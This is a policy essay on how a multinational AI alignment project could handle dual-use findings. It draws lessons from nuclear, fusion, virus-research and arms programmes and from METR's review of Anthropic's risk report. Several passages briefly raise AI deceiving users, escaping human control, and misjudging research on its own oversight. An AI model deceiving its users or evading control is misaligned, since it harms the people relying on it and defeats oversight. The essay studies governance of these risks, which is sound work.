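The main estimate depends heavily on models the public has never used. Mowshowitz thinks someone looking only at released models could reasonably argue that Anthropic made one sudden jump without a lasting change of pace, but that the internal models rule this out. Readers can see where the internal models fall on the chart, but they have to trust Anthropic's scores and METR's account of them.

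The lower figure for all developers has at least two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or its models may be less specialised for benchmarks than other companies' models. Readers can debate these explanations using published results. They will also be able to test some of the unreleased models if Anthropic sells them, though by then the company may have stronger ones.

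The cause of the acceleration is much harder to check. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, but called this judgement substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's staff did not agree on a figure. One researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal polls, staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, and a researcher who finishes an experiment sooner may still have to wait for a training run.

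The redacted report still gave outsiders useful information. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that Anthropic's models from July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. On 10 November, five days after METR published both documents, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. Readers could compare the two judgements without seeing the secret evidence, though the timing does not show that METR caused the announcement.

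#### Could Anthropic have shared more safely?

Google relied on a zero-knowledge proof for its quantum attack. METR could not have done the same because much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and even Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to combine it.

A second evaluator could read the same evidence and say whether it agreed. Anthropic has begun working with other evaluators, including SecureBio and Accenture, but no two of them will necessarily examine the same question. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argues that giving evaluators deep access is a way to be accountable without publishing information that is commercially sensitive or useful to malicious people. Mowshowitz favours the stronger remedy of having Congress demand the full report.

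Anthropic, which began hosting a team of METR staff in October, can require redactions only within categories set in advance, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). It cannot veto findings, but it decides whether a piece of information belongs in one of the categories, so the limit on redactions depends on its own interpretation. Anthropic plans to propose by 15 December how governments could support embedded evaluators.

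Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in her own name, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that people cannot develop safety standards if they have to rely on opaque judgements. Companies rarely make claims about risk that are precise enough for an auditor to confirm or refute, and nobody has settled how to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. AI evaluators are still inventing their tests, so they need more outside criticism than aircraft inspectors, who can work in private because other engineers have already agreed on the tests they use.

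### Does safety cooperation protect the largest companies?

Critics suspect that the leading AI companies want safety rules to keep out competitors. Large developers can afford lawyers, security teams and long evaluations more easily than start-ups can. Brookings' *With AI, we need both competition and safety* warns that only a handful of companies control the development of frontier models, and that these companies depend on already concentrated cloud and chip markets. If the same companies decide which safety standards are necessary, they can choose standards that they already meet.

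Some of the industry's own arguments encourage this suspicion. Amodei wrote that coordination would let developers take time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A slower race could preserve the lead of a company near the front. Redacting information that would accelerate other developers can also help incumbents, because new companies need that information to catch up.

Supporters reply that the proposals concern only a small number of very powerful models, which most start-ups do not build. None of the industry leaders whose plans Axios compared called for a broad crackdown on AI. Amodei argues that publishing safety methods helps other companies, which can adopt them without paying for the research. Brookings is concerned about concentration but does not think a country has to choose between competition and safety.

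The reply is more convincing for shared warnings than for joint limits on development. A warning about a cyberattack helps a small developer as much as a large one, if the small developer receives it. The Frontier Model Forum's members are large companies, so a start-up outside the forum may hear about a threat later or not at all. Joint limits on development are more likely to protect incumbents, because the companies that set them would also be limiting their competitors. Government oversight would reduce that risk, although the largest companies would probably still have the most influence over the officials.

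## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The 2026 arrangements are too new to show what happens when a partner leaves or a government changes its laws, but there is more evidence from the older projects. The H5N1 papers and the later funding rules appear as one case in the table.

| Case | Who decided | At what stage | What they restricted | Enforcement across borders | When a member left or lost trust |
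|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allied nuclear weapons work | Presidents and prime ministers, then Congress | During the war, and repeatedly afterwards | Topics, such as plant and weapon design | A rule of mutual consent, then each country's secrecy laws | The United States cut Britain off in 1946 and shared designs again from 1958 |
| Fusion and ITER | National governments, then ITER's members by treaty | After years of secret research; before ITER began construction | Weapons applications, controlled details and trade secrets | National export licences, with no inspectors | Russia stayed; a member that leaves keeps its licences |
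| CERN | The founding governments | Before any research | Military work, and later some partner institutions | Terms in cooperation agreements | CERN ended its agreements with Russia and Belarus, whose scientists can still read its results |
| Virus research | Funders, journals and the Dutch government, with advice from experts | After the results in 2011–12; mostly before funding since 2014 | Details in two papers, then types of experiment | Export licences, grant conditions and bans on funding | The United States stopped funding the Wuhan institute but never obtained its records |
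| F-35 | Mainly the US government | Before and during development, often case by case | An object (the source code), and data according to membership level | American licences and control of software upgrades | Turkey lost its aircraft and future work but kept its manufacturing knowledge |
| AUKUS | Three governments, largely on American terms | Before each transfer | Listed technologies, and companies and people without approval | Vetting, records and American permission for re-export | No member has left; the United States can narrow its exemption |

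### National law and promises between partners

National law usually prevailed over the partners' promises to one another. Congress overrode Roosevelt's wartime promises to Britain, and ITER's members accepted in advance that their export laws would take precedence. Ron Fouchier had a journal willing to print his bird flu paper, but he still needed a Dutch licence to publish it.

Friendly governments can also make contradictory demands. *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022) gives an example from the Second World War, when the US Patent Office could order inventors to keep their inventions secret. National Cash Register, an American company, risked losing its patent rights in Britain unless it pursued an application there, but an American secrecy order prohibited it from doing so.

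AUKUS is a counterexample, because Congress created an exemption for the partnership, and Australia and Britain changed their own laws to qualify. Congress had also changed the law for Britain in 1958. Legislators knew about the partnership both times and could set conditions, whereas in 1946 they did not know that Roosevelt had promised anything. A project may be able to get the law changed if it involves legislators early. But both exceptions depended mainly on American legislators, and a partner with less to offer might not get one.

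### Separating the dangerous part

Governments declassified magnetic fusion research in 1958 but kept weapons applications secret. Inertial fusion research overlapped more with bomb design than magnetic fusion did, and it stayed largely secret for decades. CERN's founders avoided the dual-use problem by leaving a reactor out of the laboratory.

The H5N1 papers complicate this pattern. The journals could easily have cut the dangerous details, but flu specialists thought the shortened papers would add nothing useful. Cutting details works only if the intended readers need them less than an attacker does.

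Tritium processing is a stronger counterexample, because it was useful for both reactors and warheads, and the United States still shared some of it with ITER under licences that named the technology and the recipients. When a result's civilian and military uses cannot be separated, a project can sometimes still share it with a limited group, even if it would not publish it. Governments can also open a field without fully separating its uses, as the United States did with much of inertial fusion in 1993, when scientists abroad were already publishing similar work.

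### Rules made before and after the result

The H5N1 dispute suggests that a result is hard to restrict once it exists. Nobody had set up a way to share the details with selected scientists, and officials could not create one in time. ITER's members had an easier task because they agreed who could use an invention before anyone knew who would make it.

But the American secrecy orders worked quite well, even though they applied to inventions that already existed. Patent examiners passed sensitive applications to reviewers from four government agencies, and one agency's recommendation was enough for an order. All four had to agree before the Patent Office could lift it. Inventors who broke an order faced up to two years in prison.

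The office issued about 11,200 orders, and in 1945 it lifted nearly all those still in force. Gross compared new words from the titles of secret patents with words from other patents and found that those from the secret patents, such as "radar", became much more common in print after 1945. This is good evidence that the orders limited public disclosure, although it cannot show whether spies obtained the inventions.

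The Patent Office succeeded because it could threaten almost everyone who had the information. The officials handling the H5N1 papers had to deal with two research teams, an American journal, a British journal and potential readers in many countries, and no single authority had power over all of them. Rules agreed in advance also achieve little unless someone enforces them. EcoHealth Alliance had accepted a limit on virus growth before the disputed experiment, but it submitted the relevant report almost two years late, and NIH seems not to have asked for it during most of that time.

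### Contribution, trust and access

Under both the F-35 programme and the 1958 law, a partner had to bring something of its own before it received much. The F-35 programme gave larger contributors more influence and broader rights to use its data. The 1958 law allowed American weapon designs to be shared only with allies that had already made progress on their own.

Britain's experience shows that contributing to a project does not guarantee access to its results. Britain contributed scientists and ideas to the wartime bomb but lost access in 1946. It later paid more than any other foreign partner for the F-35 and did not get the source code. Contributing seems to have secured access when the United States was already fairly willing to share the information. The Soviet Union had contributed nothing to American permissive action links and was not trusted, but American officials explained the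 idea to the Soviets because a safer Soviet arsenal also protected the United States.

Trust between governments is also weak evidence that everyone who works for them is reliable. According to an interview published by Voices of the Manhattan Project, an oral history archive, Soviet intelligence at first struggled to contact the people Moscow had named in the United States. For a couple of years its main source on the Manhattan Project was Britain, because Britain and the United States had partly merged their programmes.

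### What secrecy bought

Secrecy accounts for only part of the American monopoly on nuclear weapons, which lasted from July 1945 to August 1949. In *How Long Until Armageddon?*, Gordin argues that uranium shortages and damaged industry delayed the Soviet bomb more than the physics did. A trust set up under General Groves controlled 97% of the world's known uranium, so the United States was withholding uranium as well as information.

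Spies reduced the benefit of secrecy further. The Federation of American Scientists cites estimates that spying saved Soviet scientists about two years. If that is right, the monopoly might have lasted six years with perfect security. Nobody can know how long it would have lasted without secrecy.

Secrecy also made it harder for Americans to predict when their nuclear monopoly would end. Groves told the Senate in November 1945 that the Soviet Union would probably need 15 to 20 years to build a bomb if it worked in complete secrecy. In September 1948 the CIA thought the first Soviet test would most likely come in mid-1953, almost four years later than it did. Gordin found that people with more access to secrets tended to give longer estimates and that several less informed people came closer. The agencies could not easily combine what they knew, and many forecasters did not know about the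 uranium monopoly.

American secrecy delayed the Soviet Union, but it also slowed Britain, an ally, which had to repeat expensive work. Britain tested its first bomb three years after the Soviet Union, though it had also begun its postwar programme late and had fewer resources.

It is even harder to identify a benefit in the other cases:

- **Fusion.** Seven years of secrecy about the American magnetic fusion programme bought very little, since the three countries had reached similar designs by 1958. The longer restrictions on inertial fusion may have protected weapons knowledge, but the public record cannot show who would have used it.
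- **CERN.** It had few secrets to protect, and its delays in releasing inventions and data served patents and scientific credit, not security.
- **Virus research.** The advice to redact the H5N1 papers delayed them by about half a year at most. Nobody can tell whether that prevented an attack or whether later funding rules prevented an accident, because an attack or accident that never happens leaves no evidence of its cause.
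- **F-35.** Turkey left without the source code or the aircraft, which limited what Russia could have learned through it. Whether Russia would otherwise have obtained them is unknown.
- **AUKUS.** The available figures measure how much trade the governments freed from licences. They do not show whether the remaining restrictions prevented any leaks.

The harm from secrecy is sometimes easier to measure. Gross found that companies heavily affected by the wartime secrecy orders moved their patenting into other fields, and that the effect lasted until at least 1960. Inventions that stayed secret for longer led to fewer later inventions. Applications that officials had considered for secrecy but left open showed no such effect, which makes it more likely that the orders were responsible. Large companies suffered less than small ones. A project that restricts alignment findings could similarly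 harm university groups more than large developers if only the developers can repeat the work.

### How alignment research compares

Companies do most of the important work on alignment and usually decide what to release, just as scientists made the early decisions about atomic secrecy. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) points out that physicists began withholding results before the US government took control, because they feared a German bomb. The government could then insist on secrecy partly because it supplied the factories that a bomb required. AI companies build their own data centres, so a government cannot rely on offering facilities in return for secrecy. The paper suggests the Atomic Energy Act as a model for classifying sensitive AI research, even outside government, provided that the rules respect constitutional limits.

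The cases differ in when researchers recognized the dual use. The Manhattan Project's leaders knew from the beginning that they were making a weapon. An alignment researcher may discover only later that a method also makes a model more capable, as happened with training on human feedback. A collaboration could set rules in advance for who reviews a finding and how quickly, but a fixed list of forbidden topics would miss some important ones.

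The cases differ in what governments can restrict. Harris, in *Concluding Observations*, compared nuclear, biological and information technology and found nuclear the easiest to govern and information technology the hardest. Only about 15 countries had plants for enriching uranium or reprocessing spent fuel. Governments that coordinate export controls on biology had to list more than 125 pathogens and toxins. Most cyber weapons needed no special materials or facilities.

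An alignment method is closer to a cyber weapon in this respect, because people can copy an idea or a piece of code very easily. Some researchers propose controlling advanced chips much as governments control uranium. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, a review of 43 works, Hatz (2025) notes that chips are harder to detect than uranium and that releasing a trained model has no direct nuclear equivalent. Chip controls would also do little to stop an alignment method from spreading among companies that already have strong models, because a method such as human feedback can need very little extra computing.

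The cases differ in how easily the dangerous details can be separated from the useful ones. Some alignment research resembles the H5N1 papers, because the same details help both well-meaning readers and those who would misuse them. Separation may be easier in research on how to check whether a country is keeping an agreement. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, conclude that research on such verification methods and on shared protocols may be particularly suitable for cooperation between rivals. The Joint Verification Experiment of 1988 is a nuclear precedent. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) describes how American and Soviet experts tested ways to measure underground explosions, so that each side could check the other's compliance with a treaty on nuclear tests. Their governments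 were still competing over the weapons themselves at the time.

ITER's promise of peaceful use would be hard to enforce, and an alignment project would have the same difficulty if a member used a safety method to improve a military system. To check for this, inspectors might need to see the member's training code and unreleased models, which would reveal far more than the shared method. Anthropic's redactions of METR's report suggest that companies would be reluctant to allow such access, even when the inspectors are not competitors.

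*What happens when a member leaves.* The United States could keep Turkey's jets, but a member that left an alignment project would keep whatever its researchers had learned or copied. The project could stop sending the former member new findings. It could also withdraw access to a tool that ran only on the project's own computers, which is closer to how the United States controls F-35 software.

#### Whether a rival's safety is worth the risk

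Alignment research has one advantage over most weapons research, since every country could benefit if a rival's systems became less likely to escape control. Permissive action links are the best historical comparison. Bucknall and colleagues distinguish between two objections to sharing such research. Joint work might make AI more capable everywhere, or it might help a rival catch up. A country far ahead may care most about rivals catching up, while someone mainly worried about catastrophe would object to more capable AI even if no country gained an advantage.

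Safety methods can also encourage people to take more risks. In one of the models Hatz reviews, investment in safety could increase the danger by leading competitors to deploy less mature systems sooner. American officials had a similar fear about giving Pakistan locks for its nuclear weapons.

The value of restricting a finding also depends on how soon others would discover it. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) argue in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* that publication is more likely to help defenders when good defences are available, and that secrecy protects less when attackers can make the discovery independently. AI systems that do research could make independent discovery much faster. The philosopher Toby Ord, whose work Hatz discusses, expects key ideas to leak even from an AI project as secure as Los Alamos. He therefore thinks developers should not leave safety research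 until just before they build very powerful systems.

Governments may still be unwilling to accept restrictions. Harris found that they usually accept them only when they see a serious threat to human life or expect a sufficient reward. Hiroshima had shown everyone what nuclear weapons could do, but there is no comparable agreement about the risks of AI. Access to useful alignment methods could be part of the reward for joining a project, though sharing them would also increase the number of people who could misuse or leak them.

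### Limits of the comparison

Six cases are too few to show that any of these patterns is a general rule, and the cases are not independent. The United States was a member or major funder in every case except CERN, which it encouraged Europeans to create, and the same American laws appear repeatedly. Projects led by China or India might show different patterns.

The cases are also well known, which is partly why they can be compared. The comparison can miss successes, because a secret that a joint project kept may still be secret, and failures, because governments rarely publicise partnerships they abandoned or leaks they never traced. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) covers agreements on nuclear, chemical and biological security and on export controls, but it leaves out attempts that never produced an agreement.

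Hatz argues that the nuclear analogy can be useful even where it fails, because we can learn from why a policy would not work for AI. This is a reasonable case for using history to find possible problems, but it gives less support to predicting how well a particular rule would work.

Researchers can study only some of the wartime secrecy orders, even though the orders ended long ago and left extensive government files. Gross identified about three-quarters of them in the main records. He also excluded Manhattan Project patents, because officials had treated them differently and kept them secret after the war.

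## Rules a shared alignment project could adopt

A shared alignment project could be an open laboratory modelled on CERN, a closed one guarded like a weapons site, or a network in which each country keeps its own institute. The choice largely determines who sees the results.

### An open "CERN for AI"

Gary Marcus, an American cognitive scientist, was an early advocate of a "CERN for AI". He argued that a collaboration on CERN's scale would share its results globally, according to *A survey of the European Union's artificial intelligence ecosystem* (2021). *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) describes a version devoted to safety, with large computing resources and access to companies' models by agreement. Chatham House, a London think tank, says such a body would need platforms for open communication among researchers.

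Companies might hesitate to lend an unreleased model to a laboratory that publishes everything it learns. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) warns that joint safety research could spread dual-use technology and give leading companies a reason to do less of their own. It recommends joint appointments for company researchers, restrictions on membership and strong information security. Restricted membership and strong security achieve little if the project then publishes its methods. CERN's founders kept sensitive subjects out of their laboratory, but an alignment project cannot do the same because alignment is itself a sensitive subject.

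*Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025), the most detailed plan under the CERN name, proposes a European institution that would be only partly open and would cost €30–35 billion over its first three years. Universities and companies across the member countries would do most of the less sensitive research. In-house teams, often in secure buildings, would handle work with dual-use potential, such as AI cybersecurity research that could also help attackers. Full members would vote and have access to the more secure tier of research. They would initially be EU and other European Economic Area countries, with partners such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada. Partial members would see only the less sensitive work.

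The institution would publish its early models, license riskier ones to approved companies, and run the most dangerous on its own computers for customers to use remotely. This approach works better for models than for alignment methods, because a customer can use a model without learning how it works, but a researcher usually has to understand a method to apply it.

Managers would assign each research programme to a security tier after a three-month trial period. A programme that unexpectedly found a way to make models more capable might therefore share it with outside partners before anyone reconsidered the tier.

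### A closed multinational project

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) proposes a single secure facility for research on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks. No one else could legally train a model using more than a set amount of computing power. *Taking control* (2023) describes the facility's security measures: closed buildings, an isolated network, clearances and strict access rules. MAGIC would distribute the benefits of safe AI worldwide, but outside scientists would not normally see how it had produced them.

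A project with a monopoly would have much less commercial reason to hide results, and it could withhold a risky method without worrying that a competitor was about to use it. But the monopoly would depend on a worldwide ban that governments would have to enforce. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) warns that, in the worst case, an oppressive government could gain control of the whole technology. It also lists an advantage of a joint project, which is that countries could raise their contributions gradually and hold back if they became worried about security. But the ability to hold back can give a country too much leverage. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) points out that if an agreement limiting AI can end only once a particular country has joined the project, that country gains considerable influence over how long the limits last.

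In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, says he wants a secure project that is open about its aims and conduct. He proposes that companies and countries cooperate first on secure chips and data centres, then on safety, and only later on building more capable AI. He suggests testing a system that divides technical secrets among different groups, so that one leaker could not reveal everything. He concedes that too much division might make it impossible for outsiders to trust the project, and warns that excessive secrecy would deprive it of criticism and could intensify the race the project was meant to calm.

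### A network of national institutes

A network requires less of its members, because each government keeps its own staff, laws and secrets, and the institutes share tests or run them together. The existing international network has used testing software from Britain and Singapore in a joint exercise. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* suggests a similar network for verification research, where Britain, the United States and France already have relevant projects. It cites as a precedent the global network of more than 330 monitoring facilities that can detect nuclear explosions, run by an organisation with 187 member states.

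A network of institutes is better at comparing tests than at producing a new alignment method, because companies hold most of the important results and no common body can order an institute to share a finding. A coalition of middle powers could do more research by pooling resources. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) calculates that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. The coalition would still have to persuade American and Chinese companies to adopt whatever it discovered.

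### Which research rivals could share

The choice of topic may matter as much as the type of institution. Bucknall and colleagues considered four kinds of safety research that rivals might do together and asked how each could go wrong.

| Type of research | Could it make AI more capable everywhere? | Could it help a rival catch up? | Could it expose other secrets? | Could a partner use it to do harm? |
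|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification (checking claims about AI systems or computing) | Unlikely, though some methods could reveal unknown properties of a system | Avoidable if the checks cover only facts that everyone already knows | Inspectors could learn about chips or a data centre's security | A partner could hide a flaw that lets it fake compliance |
| Protocols (agreed procedures, such as how to report incidents) | Unlikely, because they mostly record existing knowledge | Minimal risk | Little risk unless the procedures are very detailed | No direct access to systems, but countries can push standards that favour them |
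| Infrastructure (shared computers and software) | Possible, because general tools also help other research | Possible, but partners would have a good chance of noticing | Possible if it builds on national facilities | Partners could misuse the computers or tamper with the software |
| Evaluations (tests of capability and safety) | Mostly indirect, as developers try to raise their scores | Ways of getting the best performance from a model could help | Tests of cyberattacks, for example, may need secret information | Joint tests may give partners access to models |

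They judged verification and protocols easier because partners can do much of the work without building a stronger system or revealing how their own systems work. The Open Skies treaty similarly let countries photograph one another's territory from the air, but only with certified sensors of a fixed resolution.

Evaluations are harder because a good test has to measure the most a model can do. Researchers found that telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its performance on many tasks. The instruction made tests more accurate, and developers later built it into some of their products. Someone trying to create a dangerous ability can also use a test for it to track their progress.

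Bucknall and colleagues judged these risks without measuring them, and they did not compare the benefits of the four areas. They say rivals should not necessarily avoid the two harder areas. They also did not assess interpretability or training methods as separate areas, although these could contribute more to alignment than an agreed form for reporting incidents.

### Navaie's disclosure levels

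Keivan Navaie of Lancaster University proposes a way to handle individual findings in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*. His four levels of disclosure are:

- **L0:** researchers publish their code, test procedures and overall results, and their data where the law allows.
- **L1:** they publish the work but remove details that could increase capabilities or help an attacker, and record why.
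- **L2:** they give sensitive material to approved outsiders who will try to repeat the work or find faults in it.
- **L3:** they announce that the material exists and why they are withholding it, then release it once the risk has fallen or defences exist.

A committee decides whether researchers may withhold material. It includes at least the lead researcher, a safety reviewer with no connection to the study, and an outside expert. The committee must state who could misuse the material, how likely and serious the harm would be, whether redaction or limited access would reduce it, which level of restriction it has chosen, and when it will reconsider. Omitting any of these is a reason to refuse the restriction.

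A public log names the committee members and lists the kinds of material withheld. Anyone who thinks a restriction is too broad, has lasted too long or came from a biased committee can challenge it. A new committee, with at least half its members new to the case, then reviews the decision.

This procedure is much clearer than the one American officials had for the H5N1 papers, but it sets no deadline for a decision, and the lead researcher helps judge their own work. A spy could also use the log to learn what is worth stealing, as a spy could have used a draft declassification guide in 1947. Navaie designed the system for journals, funders and laboratories, so it does not settle what happens when two governments disagree.

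It has also had very little testing. Navaie's team scored eight well-known alignment papers against the wider set of research standards that includes the disclosure levels. A second person scored three of them and agreed with 83% of the team's 24 scores. This shows that people can apply the scoring system fairly consistently, but not that a committee would make good decisions about dangerous findings. Navaie plans larger tests and eventually a trial with a journal, funder or laboratory, and calls the standards a proposal until then.

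### A procedure for joint findings

A multinational project could combine these ideas with rules that worked, or were missing, in the historical cases. The deadlines and votes below are illustrative, and nobody has tried the whole combination.

1. **Sort topics before work starts.** The members agree a guide with three lists: open, review and restricted. Verification and protocols start as open, interpretability and training methods go to review, and tests involving weapons are restricted. Researchers who find an unexpected gain in capabilities must report it within 24 hours, and the finding then goes to review whatever its original list. Members revise the guide every year.
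2. **Name who decides, and by when.** A panel of five has 30 days. It includes scientists from different member countries, a security specialist and someone from outside the project. The authors give evidence but do not vote. Restricting a finding takes three votes. If the panel misses its deadline, it has another 30 days, after which the authors may publish unless the topic was on the restricted list.
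3. **Arrange licences early.** Governments license the likely topics and recipients before research begins, as the United States did for ITER's tritium technology. A government can still apply its own law to work from its territory, but it must object within the panel's deadline and cannot veto findings made elsewhere.
4. **Choose an access tier.** The panel decides who receives the method and publishes as much of the evidence as it safely can.
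5. **Allow appeals and set an expiry date.** Authors, members and outside scientists can appeal to five new people, who have 30 days. Every restriction ends after 12 months unless a panel votes to renew it. It ends sooner if someone else publishes the same finding.
6. **Settle what a departing member keeps.** It may go on using the findings it has received for the agreed purposes, but must protect restricted ones until their restrictions end. It receives no new findings and loses access to tools on the project's computers. The remaining members keep their rights to use what it contributed.

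| Access tier | Who belongs to it | What they receive |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Anyone | The safety claim, evidence that does not give away the method, and a short notice of any restriction |
| Members | Named researchers at approved universities, institutes and companies in member countries | The full method, under signed terms |
| Secure | A few cleared specialists, including a team that did not produce the finding | Access at an approved site, with no copies to take home |

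The first step also lets members favour some kinds of research. *International AI projects should promote differential AI development*, a note from the Oxford research group Forethought, argues that joint projects should speed up helpful capabilities as well as restrict the most dangerous ones. A guide could therefore give a tool for finding software flaws a faster route to publication if it were likely to help defenders more than attackers.

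To see where the procedure might fail, suppose the United States, Britain, Germany and China set up a project and its researchers produce these three results.

#### A way to verify computing use

Suppose engineers in Munich and Beijing find a way to confirm how much computing a company used to train a model without seeing the model or its data. The project lists this topic as open, so they publish the design and code and offer rewards to anyone who finds a flaw. Publishing is also the best protection against a backdoor, because members can check the work themselves instead of trusting one another's engineers.

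During testing, the engineers discover a weakness in a widely used chip. The discovery goes to the review panel, which restricts it to the secure tier, tells the manufacturer and publishes the details once there is a fix.

Chinese law could delay the work before publication. China's draft export controls cover some technology for computing clusters, so the Beijing engineers might need a licence to send their half of the design to Munich. A chipmaker could also refuse to reveal how its hardware works. Bucknall and colleagues note that some proposed devices avoid part of this problem because they do not depend on a particular chip's design.

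Getting countries to use the method would probably be harder than publishing it. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* argues that all countries would benefit from adopting standard verification technology, but a government secretly training a very large model would have a strong reason not to adopt it. Publication also would not give inspectors the right to enter that government's data centres.

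#### An interpretability method that cuts training costs

Suppose a company in California finds a better way to detect whether a model is planning to deceive its users, and the same insight lets developers train an equally capable model for 10% less. The researchers report the saving within 24 hours, and the panel first asks whether they can publish the detector without revealing how to cut the training cost. If they can, the detector becomes public and the training details go to members.

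If the two can't be separated, the panel has to estimate how much the saving matters. If other research already cuts the cost of training a model of a given ability by two-thirds each year, a further 10% saving is worth about five weeks of ordinary progress. If costs fall by five-sixths a year, it is worth about three weeks. At five weeks, sharing the method with members only is slightly better under the illustrative numbers used earlier for the publication rule. The panel therefore restricts the method to members, but only for six months because the advantage being protected is fairly small, and publishes the evidence that the detector works.

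This would be difficult to achieve in practice. A company that spends $1 billion on training would save $100 million, so it might claim it made the discovery outside the project. The American government might also object to giving Chinese developers the saving.

In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue that every country has an incentive to share solutions to alignment, because none benefits if a rival loses control of its AI. This is a good argument for sharing the detector, but it is weaker when the document describing it also makes the rival's next model cheaper.

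The method is probably not on the American export control list, but the government could add it. If the project restricted the method, any American university involved would lose its fundamental research exemption, and competition authorities might ask why a group of companies was sharing a cost saving but withholding it from smaller rivals. If the members could not resolve these problems, the company would probably keep the method to itself or publish it. The project could still ask for a version of the detector that runs on the company's computers, so that others could check a model without learning the training method, although they would have to trust the company with their models.

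#### A test set containing sensitive biology

British scientists write questions to test whether a model could help someone make a virus more transmissible. The topic was restricted from the start, so they work at a secure site and only a few people see the questions and answers. The public learns what the test is for, how the scientists score it and, in general terms, how models perform.

Keeping the questions secret also helps keep the test scientifically valid. If they reached the internet, developers might train on them by accident, and a model could then score well by repeating memorized answers. A separate team still has to check the questions, because an ambiguous one could make a safe model look dangerous.

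A Chinese company would need to have its model tested on questions the company could not see, and would not want to send the model to Britain. Bucknall and colleagues point to early experiments with secure testing environments that keep the test data private. A similar system might protect both sides, but each would have to trust the hardware and software.

National law could prevent even this limited sharing. Britain could classify the questions. German scientists might need a licence to discuss them with colleagues outside the EU, as Ron Fouchier needed one before the Geneva meeting on bird flu. If American federal money had paid for the biology, the 2026 funding policy could exclude the Chinese laboratory altogether.

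The members could then each write their own questions and share only the scoring rules and results. They would need to agree only on a protocol, which is easier than agreeing on a joint evaluation. But the results would be harder to trust, because China and Britain could not check whether each other's tests were fair. When the restriction came up for renewal after 12 months, the panel would probably extend it, because the biology might stay dangerous much longer than a finding that slightly reduced training costs.

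### Would the rules do more harm than good?

Any method that hundreds of researchers can read is likely to leak eventually. Tiers would offer little protection against leaks by a leading researcher whose work covered several sensitive topics, as Klaus Fuchs's did. The rules are more useful for findings that need only a few months' protection than for ones that would stay dangerous for decades. A leak of the cost-saving method would be a setback, but it would also spread the detector. A leak of the biology test would have no comparable benefit, which justifies keeping the test at very few sites.

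A month-long review could delay a safety method until after developers release their next models, when it may be less useful. The open list avoids this delay for routine work. Suppose the project produces 400 findings a year and sends 40 of them to the panel. If each review takes 30 days, the panel will have about three cases at any time. If automated researchers increased output tenfold, the project would have about 33 cases under review and would need more panels or a longer open list. AI could help sort the findings, but people should still decide on the restrictions, because a model might misjudge research on how to control models like itself.

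A separate team should have to repeat the work behind a restricted finding before members rely on it, because restricting a method reduces the number of people who can notice that it does not work. Otherwise, several countries could adopt the same faulty detector and all miss the same deception. Published findings may also go unchecked. In a pilot survey of ten alignment papers, Navaie found none that cited an independent replication, outside audit or external attempt to break its main claim. The sample was small and Navaie scored it alone, but the result suggests that a project should pay for checks even when it publishes.

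The members' tier could entrench the largest developers by giving them an early look at useful research while smaller rivals wait. Petropoulos and colleagues would let companies advise the institution they propose but leave control to governments. But their plan would license some advanced models in exchange for funding, which favours richer companies. A project could reduce this problem by admitting small developers on the same security terms and charging them little or nothing.

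Countries outside the project have a similar complaint. Withholding the project's best safety methods from them would make their systems more dangerous, and some of the harm could cross borders. Forethought's *Article Series* recommends that a coalition building AGI give major benefits to countries that do not take part, along with credible assurances about their sovereignty. An alignment project could apply this by testing those countries' models for free. A restricted method would then give them some protection before the restriction expired, although they would depend on the members to provide it.
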